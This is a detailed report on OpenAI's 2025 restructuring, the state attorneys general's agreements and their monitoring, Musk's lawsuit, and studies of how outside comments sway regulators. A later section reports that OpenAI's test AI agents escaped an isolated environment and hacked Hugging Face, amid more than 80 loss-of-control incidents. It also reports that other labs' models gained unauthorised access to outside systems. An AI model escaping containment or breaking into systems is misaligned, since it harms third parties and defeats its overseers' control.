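Valuing control made little sense unless OpenAI could pay for it, and in that case a high enough offer might have justified a sale. The petitioners' approach had worked for Blue Cross, where the money could fund health care as effectively as the insurer had. It suited OpenAI less well, because a grant-making foundation cannot delay the release of a dangerous model.

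OpenAI mainly argued that it could not influence AGI if it fell behind its competitors, which, unlike OpenAI, could offer investors and staff ordinary shares. The letter's signatories replied that the public would gain from OpenAI winning the race only if it behaved better than its rivals, and that its legal duty to humanity was the main reason to expect this. They also gave reasons to doubt its recent conduct, including reports of rushed safety tests. Both sides had a point, since a charity has little influence if the company it controls is failing, but a successful company might not use its influence for the public without an enforceable duty to do so.

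They also noticed that OpenAI's case didn't explain why the nonprofit had to give up control. Investors had asked for a simpler capital structure, but that explained only why OpenAI might want to remove the profit caps.

### OpenAI keeps nonprofit control and drops the caps

On 5 May OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control after all. The subsidiary would still become a public benefit corporation, with ordinary shares and no profit caps.

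Ten days later, OpenAI's lawyers replied in *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) that the petitioners were asking Bonta to stop something OpenAI no longer planned to do. They argued that there was no conversion, and no loss of control to value, because the nonprofit would appoint the PBC's directors and could remove them at any time. They added that California's actions against health providers had relied on statutes about health facilities, which did not apply to OpenAI. On the charitable trust, they argued that the nonprofit's main assets were its stakes in the subsidiary, which it had received in 2019 at an independently assessed fair value and had never diverted to private use.

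On tax, the lawyers said that nonprofits often control businesses, citing the Mozilla Foundation, which controls the company that makes the Firefox browser. The comparison supports the general point but makes OpenAI look better than it should, because the Mozilla Foundation has no outside shareholders in that company to satisfy. The lawyers also cited Bonta's view that tax status was a matter for the Internal Revenue Service. His office had said so in April when it refused to let Musk sue as a relator, a decision recorded in OpenAI's *Statement of Recent Decision* (2025).

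By 15 May it was fair to call the petition out of date, although it had described the December plan accurately when the coalition filed it. OpenAI also made use of its critics in its reply, which quotes praise for the 2019 structure from the former employees' rejected brief and lists the members of a new commission to advise on the nonprofit's charitable work. One member was Robert Ross, former head of The California Endowment, the foundation created by the Blue Cross settlement.

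Hedley, Whitmer and three others thought that the announcement left the main problem unsolved. In a follow-up letter on 12 May, Not For Private Gain (2025) explained why the power to choose a PBC's directors gives the nonprofit less control than it seems to. Directors have the same legal duties whoever appoints them. Even a director who cares a great deal about safety must weigh it against shareholders' profits, and might conclude that the law requires a profitable but risky decision. The nonprofit could dismiss that director, but the replacement would face the same choice under the same law.

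The old subsidiary's operating agreement had avoided this by putting the mission above profit. The May signatories therefore asked the attorneys general to require a similar duty in the PBC's certificate of incorporation. They also wanted the nonprofit to have enough power to enforce that duty, or some other independent form of enforcement.

### What the attorneys general obtained

OpenAI gave formal notice of the restructuring on 10 and 13 October 2025, and its agreements with California and Delaware followed on 27 and 28 October, so most of the bargaining must have taken place before the notice. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) contains the fuller set of terms, which largely match Delaware's.

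On safety and security issues, the PBC's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can require changes to a model or stop its release, even if the model meets OpenAI's own risk thresholds. The committee's chair cannot sit on the PBC's board. OpenAI must publish a report on its mission every year, meet Bonta's staff regularly, and give 21 days' notice before the nonprofit consents to a change of control or a change to the PBC's mission.

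| Request | Who made it | Result | What the final terms provide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put the mission before profit in safety decisions | Not For Private Gain | Granted | Directors may consider only the mission |
| Put the mission before profit in all other decisions | Not For Private Gain | Refused | Directors balance the mission against other interests |
| Keep nonprofit control | Not For Private Gain | Partly granted | The nonprofit appoints and can remove PBC directors, but no longer manages the business |
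| Let the attorneys general enforce the mission | Not For Private Gain | Partly granted | They can act on breaches of the agreements and of the nonprofit directors' duties |
| Keep the stop-and-assist promise | Not For Private Gain | Partly granted | The PBC adopts the Charter, but its certificate of incorporation omits the promise |
| Let the nonprofit govern AGI | Not For Private Gain | Refused | The nonprofit has only its general powers over safety and directors |
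| Keep the profit caps | Not For Private Gain | Refused | Investors hold ordinary shares |
| Value the charitable assets at $97.4 billion or more | Coalition | Met on paper | The nonprofit's shares were worth about $130 billion |
| Transfer the assets to independent charities | Coalition | Refused | The same nonprofit keeps them |

Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) said the outcome was contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission but a "substantial improvement" on the December plan. Its four signatories doubted that the nonprofit would use its power over directors, because all but one of its own directors also sat on the PBC's board. Other shareholders can also remove PBC directors by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of the board in any year. Public Citizen called the new structure "impermissible".

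The agreements give the outside groups no role. Bonta can take a dispute to a San Francisco court, and he and OpenAI can end the California agreement by mutual consent. He also relied on information from OpenAI that the groups had never seen, and reserved his rights if it proved incomplete. (Whether OpenAI has kept its promises since then is a separate dispute.)

### What the nonprofit got for the profit caps

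The nonprofit's stake grew during the negotiations. In January 2025 the press reported that it might receive about $30 billion in shares, or between 9% and 19% of the company, depending on the valuation. In October it got 26%, but it gave up its claim to all profits above the caps, which could have been worth far more.

Suppose that the caps for all investors and employees added up to $1 trillion. Under the old structure, the nonprofit would receive about 2% of profits until the others reached their caps, and everything after that. Under the new structure it receives 26% throughout. If total profits come to $1 trillion, the old terms pay it about $20 billion and the new ones $260 billion. If they come to $3 trillion, the old terms pay about $2 trillion and the new ones $780 billion. Writing *P* for total profits in trillions of dollars, the two are equal when

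*P* − 1 = 0.26*P*, so *P* = 1 / 0.74 ≈ 1.35

On these made-up figures, the new terms are better for the nonprofit unless profits exceed about $1.35 trillion. OpenAI designed the 2019 caps for that extreme case, in which AGI would produce more wealth than any existing company.

The nonprofit also received a warrant, a right to more shares if the PBC's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. This restores some of what it lost, but OpenAI has not disclosed the number of shares or the details of the old caps, so outsiders cannot repeat the calculation with real numbers. Not For Private Gain also pointed out that the warrant rewards the nonprofit for fast growth, although its safety committee may sometimes need to slow the company down.

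### Musk's lawsuit ends on a time limit

The agreements did not end Musk's case. In November 2025, OpenAI argued that he was trying to "usurp" the authority of the two attorneys general (Swift, 2025, *OpenAI says Musk seeks to usurp states’ authority over for-profit transition*). California's agreement states that it does not decide anyone's rights in other litigation, and the case went to trial.

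In May 2026, the jury found that Musk had sued after a three-year limit had passed, Fortune reported. Judge Gonzalez Rogers had earlier refused to end the case on this ground because Musk offered a timeline that put him within the limit, according to the Daily Journal. The verdict was advisory, but she accepted it, and Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal, DW reported.

Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* noted that the jurors therefore did not decide the merits of the charitable trust claim or of OpenAI's defence that Musk had acted improperly by trying to hire away its staff for a rival business. The central legal argument in the petition and the open letter remains untested, and no outside group could bring it to court without an attorney general's permission.

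### Subpoenas to the critics

OpenAI also used the Musk case to demand documents from its critics. In 2025 it subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits, including Encode, the San Francisco Foundation and The Midas Project, a small group that monitors AI companies. Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, said a sheriff's deputy delivered a subpoena to his home one evening in August. By his account, OpenAI wanted his private messages with California legislators, students and former OpenAI employees. It also asked Encode for documents about a state AI safety bill the group supported.

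OpenAI said it wanted to know whether Musk was funding or directing its opponents. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, pointed out that Encode had supported Musk's request for an injunction. Calvin said Musk had not funded Encode. Encode had already stated in its amicus brief that only it and its lawyers had paid for the brief, but this did not cover its general funding, so OpenAI's question was reasonable. Documents about pending legislation were much less relevant to that question.

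A subpoena costs a company of OpenAI's size very little to send, but a group with a handful of staff has to find a lawyer, search its messages and decide what to contest while it is trying to influence the regulator. Tyler Johnston, who ran The Midas Project, said that insurers refused to cover the group after it was subpoenaed. The San Francisco Foundation was subpoenaed even though it had not filed a brief in Musk's case. An organisation deciding whether to sign the next letter may now have to budget for answering a subpoena as well as for writing the letter.

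### Why OpenAI changed its plan

The Delaware Department of Justice says that OpenAI reversed its plan after "engagement and prompting" by Jennings and Bonta, and names no outside group. That claim has a strong basis, because Jennings had opened her review months before the April letters, had hired outside counsel and the investment bank Moelis, and could take OpenAI to court. In California, the groups may have had more influence at the start. The petitioners wrote that Bonta had opened his investigation in response to concerns that they and others had raised, though this is their own account.

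OpenAI told Bonta in May that its board had changed the plan after talking to both attorneys general and consulting "civic leaders". This is weak evidence that the petitioners influenced the change. OpenAI was replying to civic leaders at the time and had reason to be polite, and by "civic leaders" it may have meant the members of its own commission.

The dates only weakly support the groups' claim. The reversal came 26 days after the petition and 18 days after the open letter. But the follow-up letter cites a February Financial Times report that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit, possibly to fend off Musk's takeover bid. So at least part of the solution was under discussion before either group wrote in April.

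Musk probably affected the decision through his lawsuit and his $97.4 billion offer. The lawsuit threatened OpenAI with a trial over the conversion, and the judge had shown some sympathy for that claim. The offer made it harder for the nonprofit to give up control for a low price. OpenAI's lawyers told Bonta in May that the offer was irrelevant because a nonprofit that kept control had nothing to sell. A letter from Meta, a competitor, added pressure but gave Bonta no new legal power.

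The investors' conditions gave OpenAI a reason to settle quickly. They also help to explain what it conceded, because OpenAI could offer ordinary shares and drop the caps without ending nonprofit control. Less than three weeks earlier, the open letter had drawn the same distinction between changing the shares and ending nonprofit control. OpenAI's concession closely matches that distinction, but its lawyers could easily have thought of this themselves.

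Some of the October terms plainly came from elsewhere. California's agreement requires OpenAI to keep working to reduce risks to teenagers, which neither the petitioners nor the open letter's drafters had requested. Bonta and Jennings had written to OpenAI about safety in September, after the suicide of a California teenager who had confided in ChatGPT and a murder-suicide in Connecticut. Bonta was also bargaining for the state's economy, not only for the charity. The agreement's first term keeps OpenAI's headquarters in California, and its preamble mentions jobs and tax revenue.

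There is a stronger case that the groups influenced two of the safeguards. In May they asked for the PBC's certificate of incorporation to include a duty to the mission, and in October the attorneys general obtained one, limited to safety and security. PBCs do not normally have such a clause. However, Jennings says the safety mission was a priority from the start of her review, and her lawyers could have taken the idea from the old operating agreement.

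The other is the Charter. Encode had raised the Charter's stop-and-assist promise in December 2024. The open letter called for it in April, and the letter's drafters noted in May that it was still missing. A lawyer in Jennings's office later told the Financial Times that the Charter was one of the key concessions. Nobody in her office has said where the request came from, and anyone reviewing OpenAI would have read the Charter. But it was not among the three priorities Jennings listed for her review, and the groups had spent months explaining why it mattered.

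Even without the letters, Jennings and Bonta would probably have insisted on some form of nonprofit control, because the December plan removed most of their authority over OpenAI's business. They would have been less likely to settle on the same wording for the safety duty or to bargain for the Charter.

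## OpenAI after the agreements: outsiders check whether promises are kept

When OpenAI completed its restructuring in October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware had 20 promises to enforce. The groups that had campaigned for some of those promises had no right to see whether OpenAI was keeping them, so they had to rely on trial testimony, OpenAI's announcements and another company's stock market filing.

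### What the attorney general gets to see

The memorandum that the California Attorney General (2025) signed with OpenAI relies mostly on private monitoring. Members of one of the nonprofit's committees must be available to meet the Attorney General's staff twice a year, and senior people from the public benefit corporation must be available four times a year. OpenAI must also give the office "timely information about its operations". Neither side has said publicly how often they meet or what they discuss.

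OpenAI must give Bonta 21 days' notice before a change of control or mission, before moving either headquarters out of California, and before weakening the special shares that let the nonprofit appoint the PBC's directors. The notice period does not start until OpenAI has supplied all the material facts, and the nonprofit pays for any experts he hires to review the change. But OpenAI can release a model or sign a huge supply contract without giving this notice.

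The public gets only the annual report on the PBC's mission, and the memorandum sets almost no requirements for the report's contents. Only Bonta and OpenAI can take a dispute to court under the memorandum. Unlike DC Appleseed in the CareFirst dispute, outside groups have no ruling to appeal, because the memorandum does not provide for a hearing.

### The condition behind Bonta's consent

A group that can show Bonta that OpenAI withheld something important gives him a reason to reopen the deal. Under paragraph 22 of the memorandum, his promise not to object depends on OpenAI having left out no facts material to his review, and on there being no material change that would require OpenAI to update what it had told him. In paragraph 28, he adds that he is relying solely on OpenAI's information and representations, and that he waives none of his rights.

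The memorandum does not say what would happen then. He could presumably object, but the restructuring has already taken place, and he would probably need a court to change it.

Outsiders would also find it hard to prove that OpenAI withheld something. They would have to show that the fact existed before the end of October 2025, that it mattered, and that OpenAI left it out of a file the public has never seen. EPIC had a similar problem in 2014, when it could not see what Facebook was telling European regulators about WhatsApp. But in spring 2026 Elon Musk's lawsuit went to trial, and some of OpenAI's internal messages and its directors' sworn testimony became public.

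### Two letters in May 2026

While the trial was still going on, EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 50 labour, philanthropic and civic groups, used that evidence in a letter to Bonta. Its members include Orson Aguilar of LatinoProsperity, who had also signed the 2025 petition. Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026), a press release dated 6 May, summarises the letter. The coalition said the trial had shown OpenAI's leaders judging the company's structure by what they stood to gain, and that the nonprofit's assets might never have been fully counted. It also said Sam Altman's text messages with Microsoft executives raised questions about whether Microsoft had hand-picked the board.

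The coalition asked for an independent valuation of the nonprofit's assets before OpenAI sold shares to the public, and for a review of whether the nonprofit's governance was independent enough. Aguilar said evidence was growing that OpenAI had "withheld important facts" from Bonta. That is the right argument under paragraph 22, but the points in the press release are mostly about motives and conflicts of interest, and they do not identify a particular fact that OpenAI kept from him. The 2025 petition had already told Bonta that people with a financial interest had gained power over the board.

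The coalition's next letter, sent in late May, a week after the jury found that Musk had sued too late, was more specific. It concerned OpenAI's contract to buy computing equipment from the chip company Cerebras Systems. Cerebras was preparing to go public, and its filing revealed that Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo had invested in it, according to Russell's *OpenAI skeptics ask Calif. AG Bonta to investigate execs' ties*. The coalition argued that these holdings triggered OpenAI's own disclosure policy and a California law on how charities approve deals in which their directors have a financial interest. It asked Bonta to investigate the contract, compel OpenAI to produce documents and find out whether the company had withheld details from his office.

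This letter resembles Prosperity Works' motion against Blackstone in New Mexico, which also named a transaction and a statute. But Prosperity Works was a party to a case, so the hearing examiners had to deal with its motion, whereas Bonta could ignore the coalition.

The dates also make it harder to show that OpenAI misled him. The *OpenAI Report Card*, published in October 2026, puts the contract's value at $20 billion and says OpenAI signed it about two months after the memorandum. Because the contract did not exist yet, the coalition would need evidence that OpenAI was already negotiating it at the time of the memorandum, or that it had hidden the investments. A conflict of interest also does not prove that OpenAI overpaid, since it needs enormous amounts of computing power and might have bought from Cerebras anyway.

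Other officials were looking at the same conflicts. The House Oversight Committee (2026) wrote to Altman about his investments on 8 May. Four days later, Montana's attorney general and nine others asked the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to examine OpenAI's filings carefully when the company went public. They wrote that state pension funds would probably have to buy its shares, according to Bloomberg Government's *State Legal Leaders Seek SEC Probe of OpenAI’s Public Offering* (2026).

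EyesOnOpenAI wrote to the SEC too. In *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, Aguilar and Bracy (2026) argued that investors needed to know that a charity controlled the company and could put its mission ahead of the share price. They also wrote that no independent appraiser had confirmed that the nonprofit received fair value. California's memorandum relies on OpenAI's representation that the deal was financially fair to the nonprofit, but Delaware had hired an investment bank, so at least one of the two states had its own financial advice.

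### Checking the promises one by one

Not For Private Gain, which had written the 2025 open letter, was more systematic and in November 2025 named five things to watch over the following year.

| What the group wanted to see | What was public by autumn 2026 |
|---|---|
| Directors who sit on both boards take their separate duties seriously | Nothing about how they handle conflicts |
| A new, independent nonprofit director with relevant expertise | Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, joined on 9 September |
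| An independent and qualified chief executive for the nonprofit | Nobody appointed as of the group's September assessment |
| Staff and experts for the Safety and Security Committee | No evidence of dedicated staff |
| More openness | The document that defines the committee's powers was still secret |

In September 2026, Not For Private Gain (2026) assessed each of OpenAI's 20 commitments. It rated OpenAI compliant on five and "presumed compliant" on eight, which generally meant that it had seen no sign of a breach. It rated OpenAI partially compliant on one and potentially noncompliant on three, and could not yet judge the other three. So lawyers who had followed OpenAI closely since before the agreements could confirm compliance with only a quarter of the commitments, though they found no clear breach of any.

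The best evidence in OpenAI's favour came from the Musk trial. Zico Kolter, who chairs the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee, testified that it had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed. He said its requests for more information had caused delays many other times, and that nobody had resisted when it used its authority. Kolter was under oath, but his testimony helped the company he oversees. He did not make clear when or why the committee stepped in, and some of the delays may predate the agreements, since the committee does. Still, the committee seems to do more than approve whatever OpenAI proposes.

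The committee may not have enough help to do much more. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no evidence that the nonprofit had any staff to help them oversee the PBC. This should be easy to fix, because the memorandum requires the PBC to provide the people and services the nonprofit reasonably needs, free of charge, and the nonprofit's board settles any disagreement. If the committee is short of staff, a likely reason is that the board has not asked for any.

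Nearly all members of the nonprofit's board also sit on the PBC's board, which may be part of the problem. Bret Taylor, who chairs both, testified that the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization" and that the PBC was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". That description doesn't fit well with the power of the nonprofit's committee to halt a release.

Not For Private Gain also questioned whether most of the PBC's directors were independent, which the agreements require. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July 2026, run companies that are OpenAI customers. But the memorandum lets the PBC's board decide whether a director's outside interests matter, so a breach would be hard to prove.

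OpenAI has a mixed record of following its own safety rules. Its Preparedness Framework sets out when a model is safe enough to release. OpenAI paused some training and testing when a model called Astra approached the framework's "critical" level of hacking ability. But OpenAI had not updated the framework since April 2025, despite saying it would review it at least once a year. The framework therefore did not specify the safeguards a model at that level would need, and OpenAI had to work them out as it went.

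The nonprofit's charitable work also started slowly. It made its first full-time hires in March 2026, and that month it said it would spend at least $1 billion over the next year. By September its stake in OpenAI was worth close to $200 billion, so the $1 billion minimum was about 0.5% of the stake. An ordinary private foundation has to pay out around 5% a year, which would be $10 billion. The comparison is a little harsh, because the nonprofit's wealth is mostly shares in a company that had not yet gone public. Not For Private Gain approved of the nonprofit's choice of causes and several of the people it had hired to run the programmes.

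### A new director and a bad report card

The agreements required OpenAI to have, within a year, a second director who served only on the nonprofit's board. It had not named one when Not For Private Gain finished its assessment. Christiano was appointed about seven weeks before the deadline and seven weeks after OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had hacked another company.

EyesOnOpenAI appears to have written the *OpenAI Report Card*, since the document quotes the coalition's May letter as its own. The *Report Card* called Christiano's appointment the "bare minimum". Only two of the nonprofit's 11 directors now serve on its board alone. The *Report Card* also suggested that the timing was a public relations move. That may be partly right, but Christiano has the expertise Not For Private Gain had asked for ten months earlier. The group probably can't take much credit for the appointment,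 since the agreements already required a second director and the hack gave OpenAI a strong reason to choose a safety specialist.

OpenAI may even have done less than the memorandum literally requires. Paragraph 14 says that "at least one current NFP [nonprofit] director" besides Kolter will serve only on the nonprofit's board. This could mean that an existing director had to leave the PBC's board. The report card accepted a newcomer as enough.

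Some of the report card's criticisms are less careful. It says OpenAI removed safety from its mission, but Not For Private Gain found no public change to the mission since the restructuring and rated OpenAI compliant. Both could be right if OpenAI changed how it describes its mission but not the wording in its certificate of incorporation, which is all the memorandum protects. The report card also says OpenAI has dissolved four safety teams since the restructuring, but the closures it describes span about two years, so at least one must have happened before the restructuring.

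### The annual report

The memorandum sets no date for OpenAI's first public report, and OpenAI had not published it by September 2026. Not For Private Gain expected the report soon after the restructuring's first anniversary in late October 2026 and listed eight topics for it to cover.

One of the most useful disclosures would be OpenAI's definition of a "safety and security" decision. The directors' duty to put the mission first and the committee's right of approval both depend on that phrase. If OpenAI defines it narrowly, both safeguards cover fewer decisions, and outsiders cannot tell. The group also wanted to know when the committee had delayed a model, what OpenAI had told it about safety incidents, and whether the nonprofit would keep its powers after OpenAI sold shares to the public. The memorandum does not specifically require OpenAI to answer any of these questions, so a vague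 report might satisfy it.

### California sues over the attack on Hugging Face

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI announced that AI agents it was testing had escaped from an isolated environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. (AI agents are programs that carry out tasks with little human direction.) The attack lasted about two and a half days. OpenAI said it realised what was happening only after Hugging Face told it.

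On 3 August, a coalition of 15 states demanded an explanation from OpenAI (Iowa Attorney General, *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI*, 2026). The states also told OpenAI to preserve all its records of the attack (MLex, *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials*, 2026). They thought the company might have broken consumer protection and data privacy laws (Pennsylvania Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). Florida had already sued OpenAI and Altman in June over other harms, accusing them of endangering children and releasing a dangerous product. Its attorney general called the suit the first state-led lawsuit against the company (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

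Bonta announced an investigation in September, served a subpoena on the 30th and sued on 16 November. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names both the nonprofit and the PBC. It alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous without adequate safeguards, missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped, and misled the public about its precautions. OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it had lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

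Bonta sued under California's public nuisance law and its Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. He wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices, repay money it obtained improperly and give up any profits from the alleged violations. He also wants penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a judge counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two defendants, the penalties would total only $400,000. A judge could count violations another way, such as by the number of people misled, but the court orders would probably matter more to OpenAI than the fines.

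OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the lawsuit appeared to single out the company over a problem that every major AI lab had identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He said OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards, and would keep working with Bonta's office. Not For Private Gain partly supports him, noting that models from Anthropic and Meta had also gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, but it considered OpenAI's incident arguably the most serious. Other companies' failures also do not rebut the charge that OpenAI misled the public about its own precautions.

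### Did the letters or the hack move the state?

The hack is a much better explanation for the lawsuit. The complaint's first nine paragraphs, which introduce the state's case, discuss the attack and similar incidents at length and mention neither the memorandum nor any advocacy group. The two laws cited on its front page are not charity laws. Elizabeth Kim, who signed the memorandum for the state, is not among the lawyers listed in the complaint. Bonta also did not ask the court for what the coalition had wanted in May, such as a new valuation of the nonprofit's assets.

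The complaint and Not For Private Gain's assessment both argue that OpenAI could have foreseen the attack. But anyone who read the long technical report OpenAI published on the attack in August could have reached the same conclusion. Bonta's office got the figure of more than 80 incidents from OpenAI, and no outside group could have made the company disclose it.

On 22 July, the day after OpenAI disclosed the hack, Aguilar and Bracy wrote that Bonta's office had confirmed an "ongoing investigation into OpenAI" in reply to their request for public records. The office probably replied before the disclosure, so it may already have been investigating something other than the hack. The coalition's letters may have prompted the investigation, but so may concerns about teenagers' safety or routine monitoring of the agreement. An open investigation can also be grounds for withholding records, so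 the reply may not mean much.

The agreement may still have given Bonta some early access. He said in September that his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start", according to *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), a Shopifreaks blog summary of a Politico report. He could have asked questions at the regular meetings the memorandum requires, though neither side has said whether he did.

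He also had practical reasons not to base the lawsuit on the memorandum. To prove a breach of its main safety promise, he would need evidence of the board's private discussions showing that the PBC's directors had considered something other than the mission, such as shareholders' profits, when they made a safety decision. Under the Unfair Competition Law, he can compare OpenAI's public statements with what it did, and he can ask for penalties, which the memorandum does not provide for.

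The memorandum could still become relevant. The complaint accuses OpenAI of answering the state's subpoenas with little more than blog posts, other public information and a few dozen redacted messages. If true, this is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's promise to give Bonta timely information about its operations, and he reserved the right to act on that separately.

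## What studies of many proceedings find about comments, briefs and letters

We can't observe how California's review of OpenAI would have gone without the open letters, but researchers can compare hundreds of decisions to see whether officials do what outsiders want more often when outsiders ask in a particular way or in large numbers. Most of this work concerns federal rulemaking, in which an agency publishes a draft regulation, invites comments from anyone and then issues a final version. Researchers can compare the two versions to see what changed. Other researchers have studied amicus briefs in the US Supreme Court. Approving a merger differs from writing a rule, so the findings carry over only roughly.

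### Why famous cases overstate influence

The Blue Cross of California and .org disputes are well known partly because officials did much of what the outsiders wanted, and magazines rarely publish articles about letters that change nothing.

Selective news coverage can make advocacy groups' letters look effective even when they have no effect. Suppose that groups send 1,000 letters asking officials to block or change a deal, and the officials never read them. In 100 cases, the officials happen to do what the letter asked for other reasons. If journalists write about half of those apparent wins and 2% of the 900 losses, the public hears of 50 wins and 18 losses, an apparent success rate of about 74%.

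Counting the losses properly solves only part of the problem, because groups also choose which cases to campaign on. *Public Pressure*, a chapter by the political scientist Devin Judge-Lord, shows that campaigns direct public attention to a small share of policies. A group's win rate doesn't measure the effect of its campaigns, since the rate will be high if the group campaigns only when it expects to win and low if it saves its campaigns for cases it will probably lose.

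*Lost in the Flood?*, by Balla, Beck and colleagues, warns against drawing general lessons from prominent cases such as its opening example, the Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA) Waters of the United States rule. In 2015 Gina McCarthy, who ran the EPA, told the Senate that the agency had received over a million comments on the draft rule and that 87.1% supported it. The final rule soon followed, in line with most of the comments. About 90% of the comments came from organised campaigns. The agency had proposed the rule itself, so most commenters were asking it to do something it already wanted to do.

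### What detailed comments achieve

Yackee and Yackee (2006) analysed over 30 federal rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001. They found that business commenters influenced the content of final rules and other commenters did not. Business influence was greater when businesses made up a larger share of the commenters.

One likely reason is that businesses file more of the detailed comments that agencies have to address. Wagner, Barnes and Peters studied 90 EPA rules on toxic substances and found that regulated firms filed the vast majority of the detailed comments and dominated informal meetings with officials, according to The Regulatory Review's *Judicially Enforced Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking Systematically Biases Results in Favor of Regulated Firms*. An agency that ignores a significant comment may lose in court, so its staff have to spend time on detailed objections. *Beyond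 Notice-and-Comment* (Holm and Goodwin, 2025) describes research suggesting that organised interests submit enormous comments partly to build a record for later lawsuits.

In the draft paper *Inequality in Agency Rulemaking*, Carpenter, Dagonel and colleagues (2024) tried to separate the effects of money and expertise. They collected all 264,709 comments on draft rules under the Dodd-Frank Act, the financial reform law of 2010. They measured a comment's success by counting the words in ten-word phrases that appeared in both the comment and the final rule but not in the draft rule.

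Richer organisations were more likely to comment. Nonprofits that commented had average assets of about $98 million, against $9 million for those that did not. Richer companies also got more of their wording into final rules. Their more expert comments seemed to explain much of this advantage, while political donations and lobbying budgets explained little of it. Each extra legal citation in a comment was associated with about 14 more words matching the final rule, while ten extra technical terms were associated with about one more.

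This is fairly good news for a small group with volunteer lawyers, since its main resource is legal expertise. But the link between wealth and success was less clear among nonprofits, and matching words are an imperfect sign of influence. Agencies publish a long explanation with each rule, and they may repeat a commenter's phrase there while rejecting it. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) reports that Love examined 854 rules from 2017 to 2023 and found that roughly two-thirds of agencies' citations to comments came with no change to the binding text. Love's explanation is that agencies cite comments to protect their decisions in court. The Justice Department's list in the HPE case was better evidence of influence than most citations because it tied each comment to a specific change.

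*The Environmental Justice Movement and Bureaucratic Policymaking*, another of Judge-Lord's chapters, has the finding closest to the work of small legal groups. In a random sample of 182 rulemakings, community groups and tribal governments were among the organisations least likely to get what they asked for. But substantive changes were more likely when public interest law organisations raised environmental justice concerns. Their lawyers may have improved the arguments, or the organisations may have picked rules that agencies were already willing to change.

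Agencies often revise draft rules even when nobody asks. In *Who Gets Heeded?*, Fan and Yao (2026) used language models to break 29 EPA rules into 12,243 separate obligations, such as deadlines and pollution limits, and to match comments to them. Commenters addressed only 5.6% of the obligations. The EPA revised 69.0% of those that drew five or more commenters, but it also revised 51.5% of the rest. A group that asks for a change and gets one therefore may not have caused it.

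Most of that gap may come from differences between rules. When Fan and Yao compared obligations within the same rule, the odds of revision were 1.54 times as high for the heavily discussed ones, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.83 to 2.87. That range includes both slightly lower odds and much higher odds. Their "revised" category also includes mere editing, and their software was poor at telling edits from real changes.

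Small groups may be at less of a disadvantage when they comment on artificial intelligence. Tran and colleagues studied 2,664 substantial comments in 40 federal proceedings on AI. For comments of the same length, businesses cited less evidence than others, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and law. The study did not test whether agencies acted on what commenters supplied. But Tran and colleagues cite a survey of 115 former EPA regulators, in which respondents valued comments with data and technical recommendations.

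### What mass campaigns add

A mass comment campaign produces many identical or nearly identical messages, usually from a template that an organisation gives its supporters. Balla and colleagues compared 1,049 such campaigns on 22 Obama-era EPA rules with a sample of 417 comments that organisations had written themselves.

| | Organisations' own comments | Mass campaigns |
|---|---|---|
| Share the EPA mentioned in its responses | 79% | 81% |
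| Average number of mentions | 14 | 3 |
| Average share of requests that matched the final rule | 42% | 26% |
| Most common source | Regulated industries (81%) | Groups that favour strict rules (68%) |

The EPA almost always acknowledged the campaigns, but it discussed them much less than detailed comments, and their requests matched its final rules less often. The gap in matching was not statistically significant in one of the three models that Balla and colleagues tried. The comparison also cannot show that detail caused the differences, because industry wrote most of the detailed comments and environmental and allied groups ran most of the campaigns. Requests in longer campaign letters matched final rules slightly more often, but the effect was too small to matter.

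Judge-Lord objects to comparing form letters with technical comments. The Sierra Club's lawyers may send a long analysis while its digital team collects signatures as part of the same effort. The useful comparison is between technical comments backed by a campaign and those without one.

For *Policy Influence*, Judge-Lord selected 31 rules with mass campaigns and 45 without. Research assistants read the comments, sorted the organisations into 256 coalitions (102 of them a single organisation) and scored each coalition from −2 (the rule moved the opposite way) to 2 (the agency did most of what the coalition asked). The analysis controlled for differences between agencies and presidents, the coalition's size, and whether it supported the draft rule.

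Judge-Lord found little evidence that campaigns helped. Public interest coalitions that ran a campaign scored about a point lower than similar coalitions that did not. Comparing each organisation with itself on other rules gave much the same result. A petition is unlikely to make an agency move a full point away from what a coalition wants, so these groups probably campaign hardest when they are losing.

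Two of Judge-Lord's examples show how little the number of comments can matter. A coalition of 15 environmental organisations gathered about 944,000 comments on the Waters of the United States rule and scored 1 for success. In an earlier rulemaking on fine particle pollution, three organisations led by EarthJustice ran no campaign and also scored 1. Whether a coalition supported the draft rule predicted its success much better. Supporters scored about 1.5 points higher than opponents, which suggests that outsiders do best when they push for changes that officials already favour.

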